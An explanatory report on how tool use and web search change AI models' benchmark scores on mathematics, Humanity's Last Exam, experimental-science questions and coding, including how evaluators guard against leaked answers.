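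Mathematics scores have risen as much. GPT-5.4 solved 98.6% of the MATH problems in Li, Song and colleagues' runs without tools, whereas QwQ with search and refinement solved 86.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems written to challenge AI models. Some of this progress comes from knowledge the models picked up in training and some from better reasoning, but the scores don't show how much each contributed. Models may also have seen the older public tests during training.

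Tools can still improve scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions across many subjects. The scores for the first four models below come from Wizwand's *Reasoning & General on HLE*, a list of results from February 2026. The last row comes from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on Anthropic's evaluation.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Share of missed questions recovered |
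|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.1 | 40.8 | 21% |
| GLM-4.7 | 24.8 | 42.8 | 24% |
| GLM-5 | 30.5 | 50.4 | 29% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.5 | 51.8 | 30% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 18% |

Tools added 16 to 20 points for the first four models but only eight for Claude Mythos Preview. Much of the difference arises because a stronger model has fewer wrong answers to correct. Claude Mythos Preview's gain was only slightly smaller than DeepSeek-V3.2's as a share of the questions each had missed without tools. Anthropic's run included code execution as well as search, so not all of the gain comes from retrieval.

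Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies of the exam and articles about it, so agents that search without a filter may score too high. Anthropic blocked known sources of leaked answers, had Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript, and marked an answer wrong if it came from a page about the exam. Google (2026) also used a blocklist when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think with search and code. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks models to predict the results of real experiments, switched search off because a model could have found the paper that reported the result.

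Answers to science questions built around experimental data are harder to look up. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests 28 models on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science that require reading spectra, microscope images and similar evidence. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9% without tools and 56.1% with web search. This difference of about 13 questions could be due to chance.

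Ten other models had a code interpreter as well as search, and all improved. Qwen3.8 Flash gained the most, rising from 36.6% to 45.5%. Across all 11 models, Han and colleagues attributed 708 corrected answers and 250 newly wrong ones to the tools. Retrieved facts accounted for about 48% of the corrections they classified, and analysing images with code for another 37%. Nearly half of the new errors came from models combining tool results badly with the evidence in the question, and a tenth from models that kept reasoning without finishing.

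Search has limited use on these questions because most mistakes don't come from missing facts. Across the 28 models without tools, the most common cause of error was misreading something in an image, such as a value on a spectrum. Models also often made errors because they relied on familiar textbook knowledge over what the image showed, and more background text from the web could make that worse.

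The evidence for code is thinner. OpenAI lists six coding scores for GPT-6 Astra, but none has a matched run that adds or removes search. Scores can also differ widely between models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 37.3%. The main controlled comparisons are still those in Search-o1, where searching for documents gained nothing on 112 contest problems, and Reasoning Memory, where retrieved procedures did help on contest problems. Both use self-contained problems, so they don't test whether retrieval helps with libraries that have changed since the model's training. Everyday programming often depends on such libraries, which makes it closer to the news questions that GPT-5 mini could answer only by searching.
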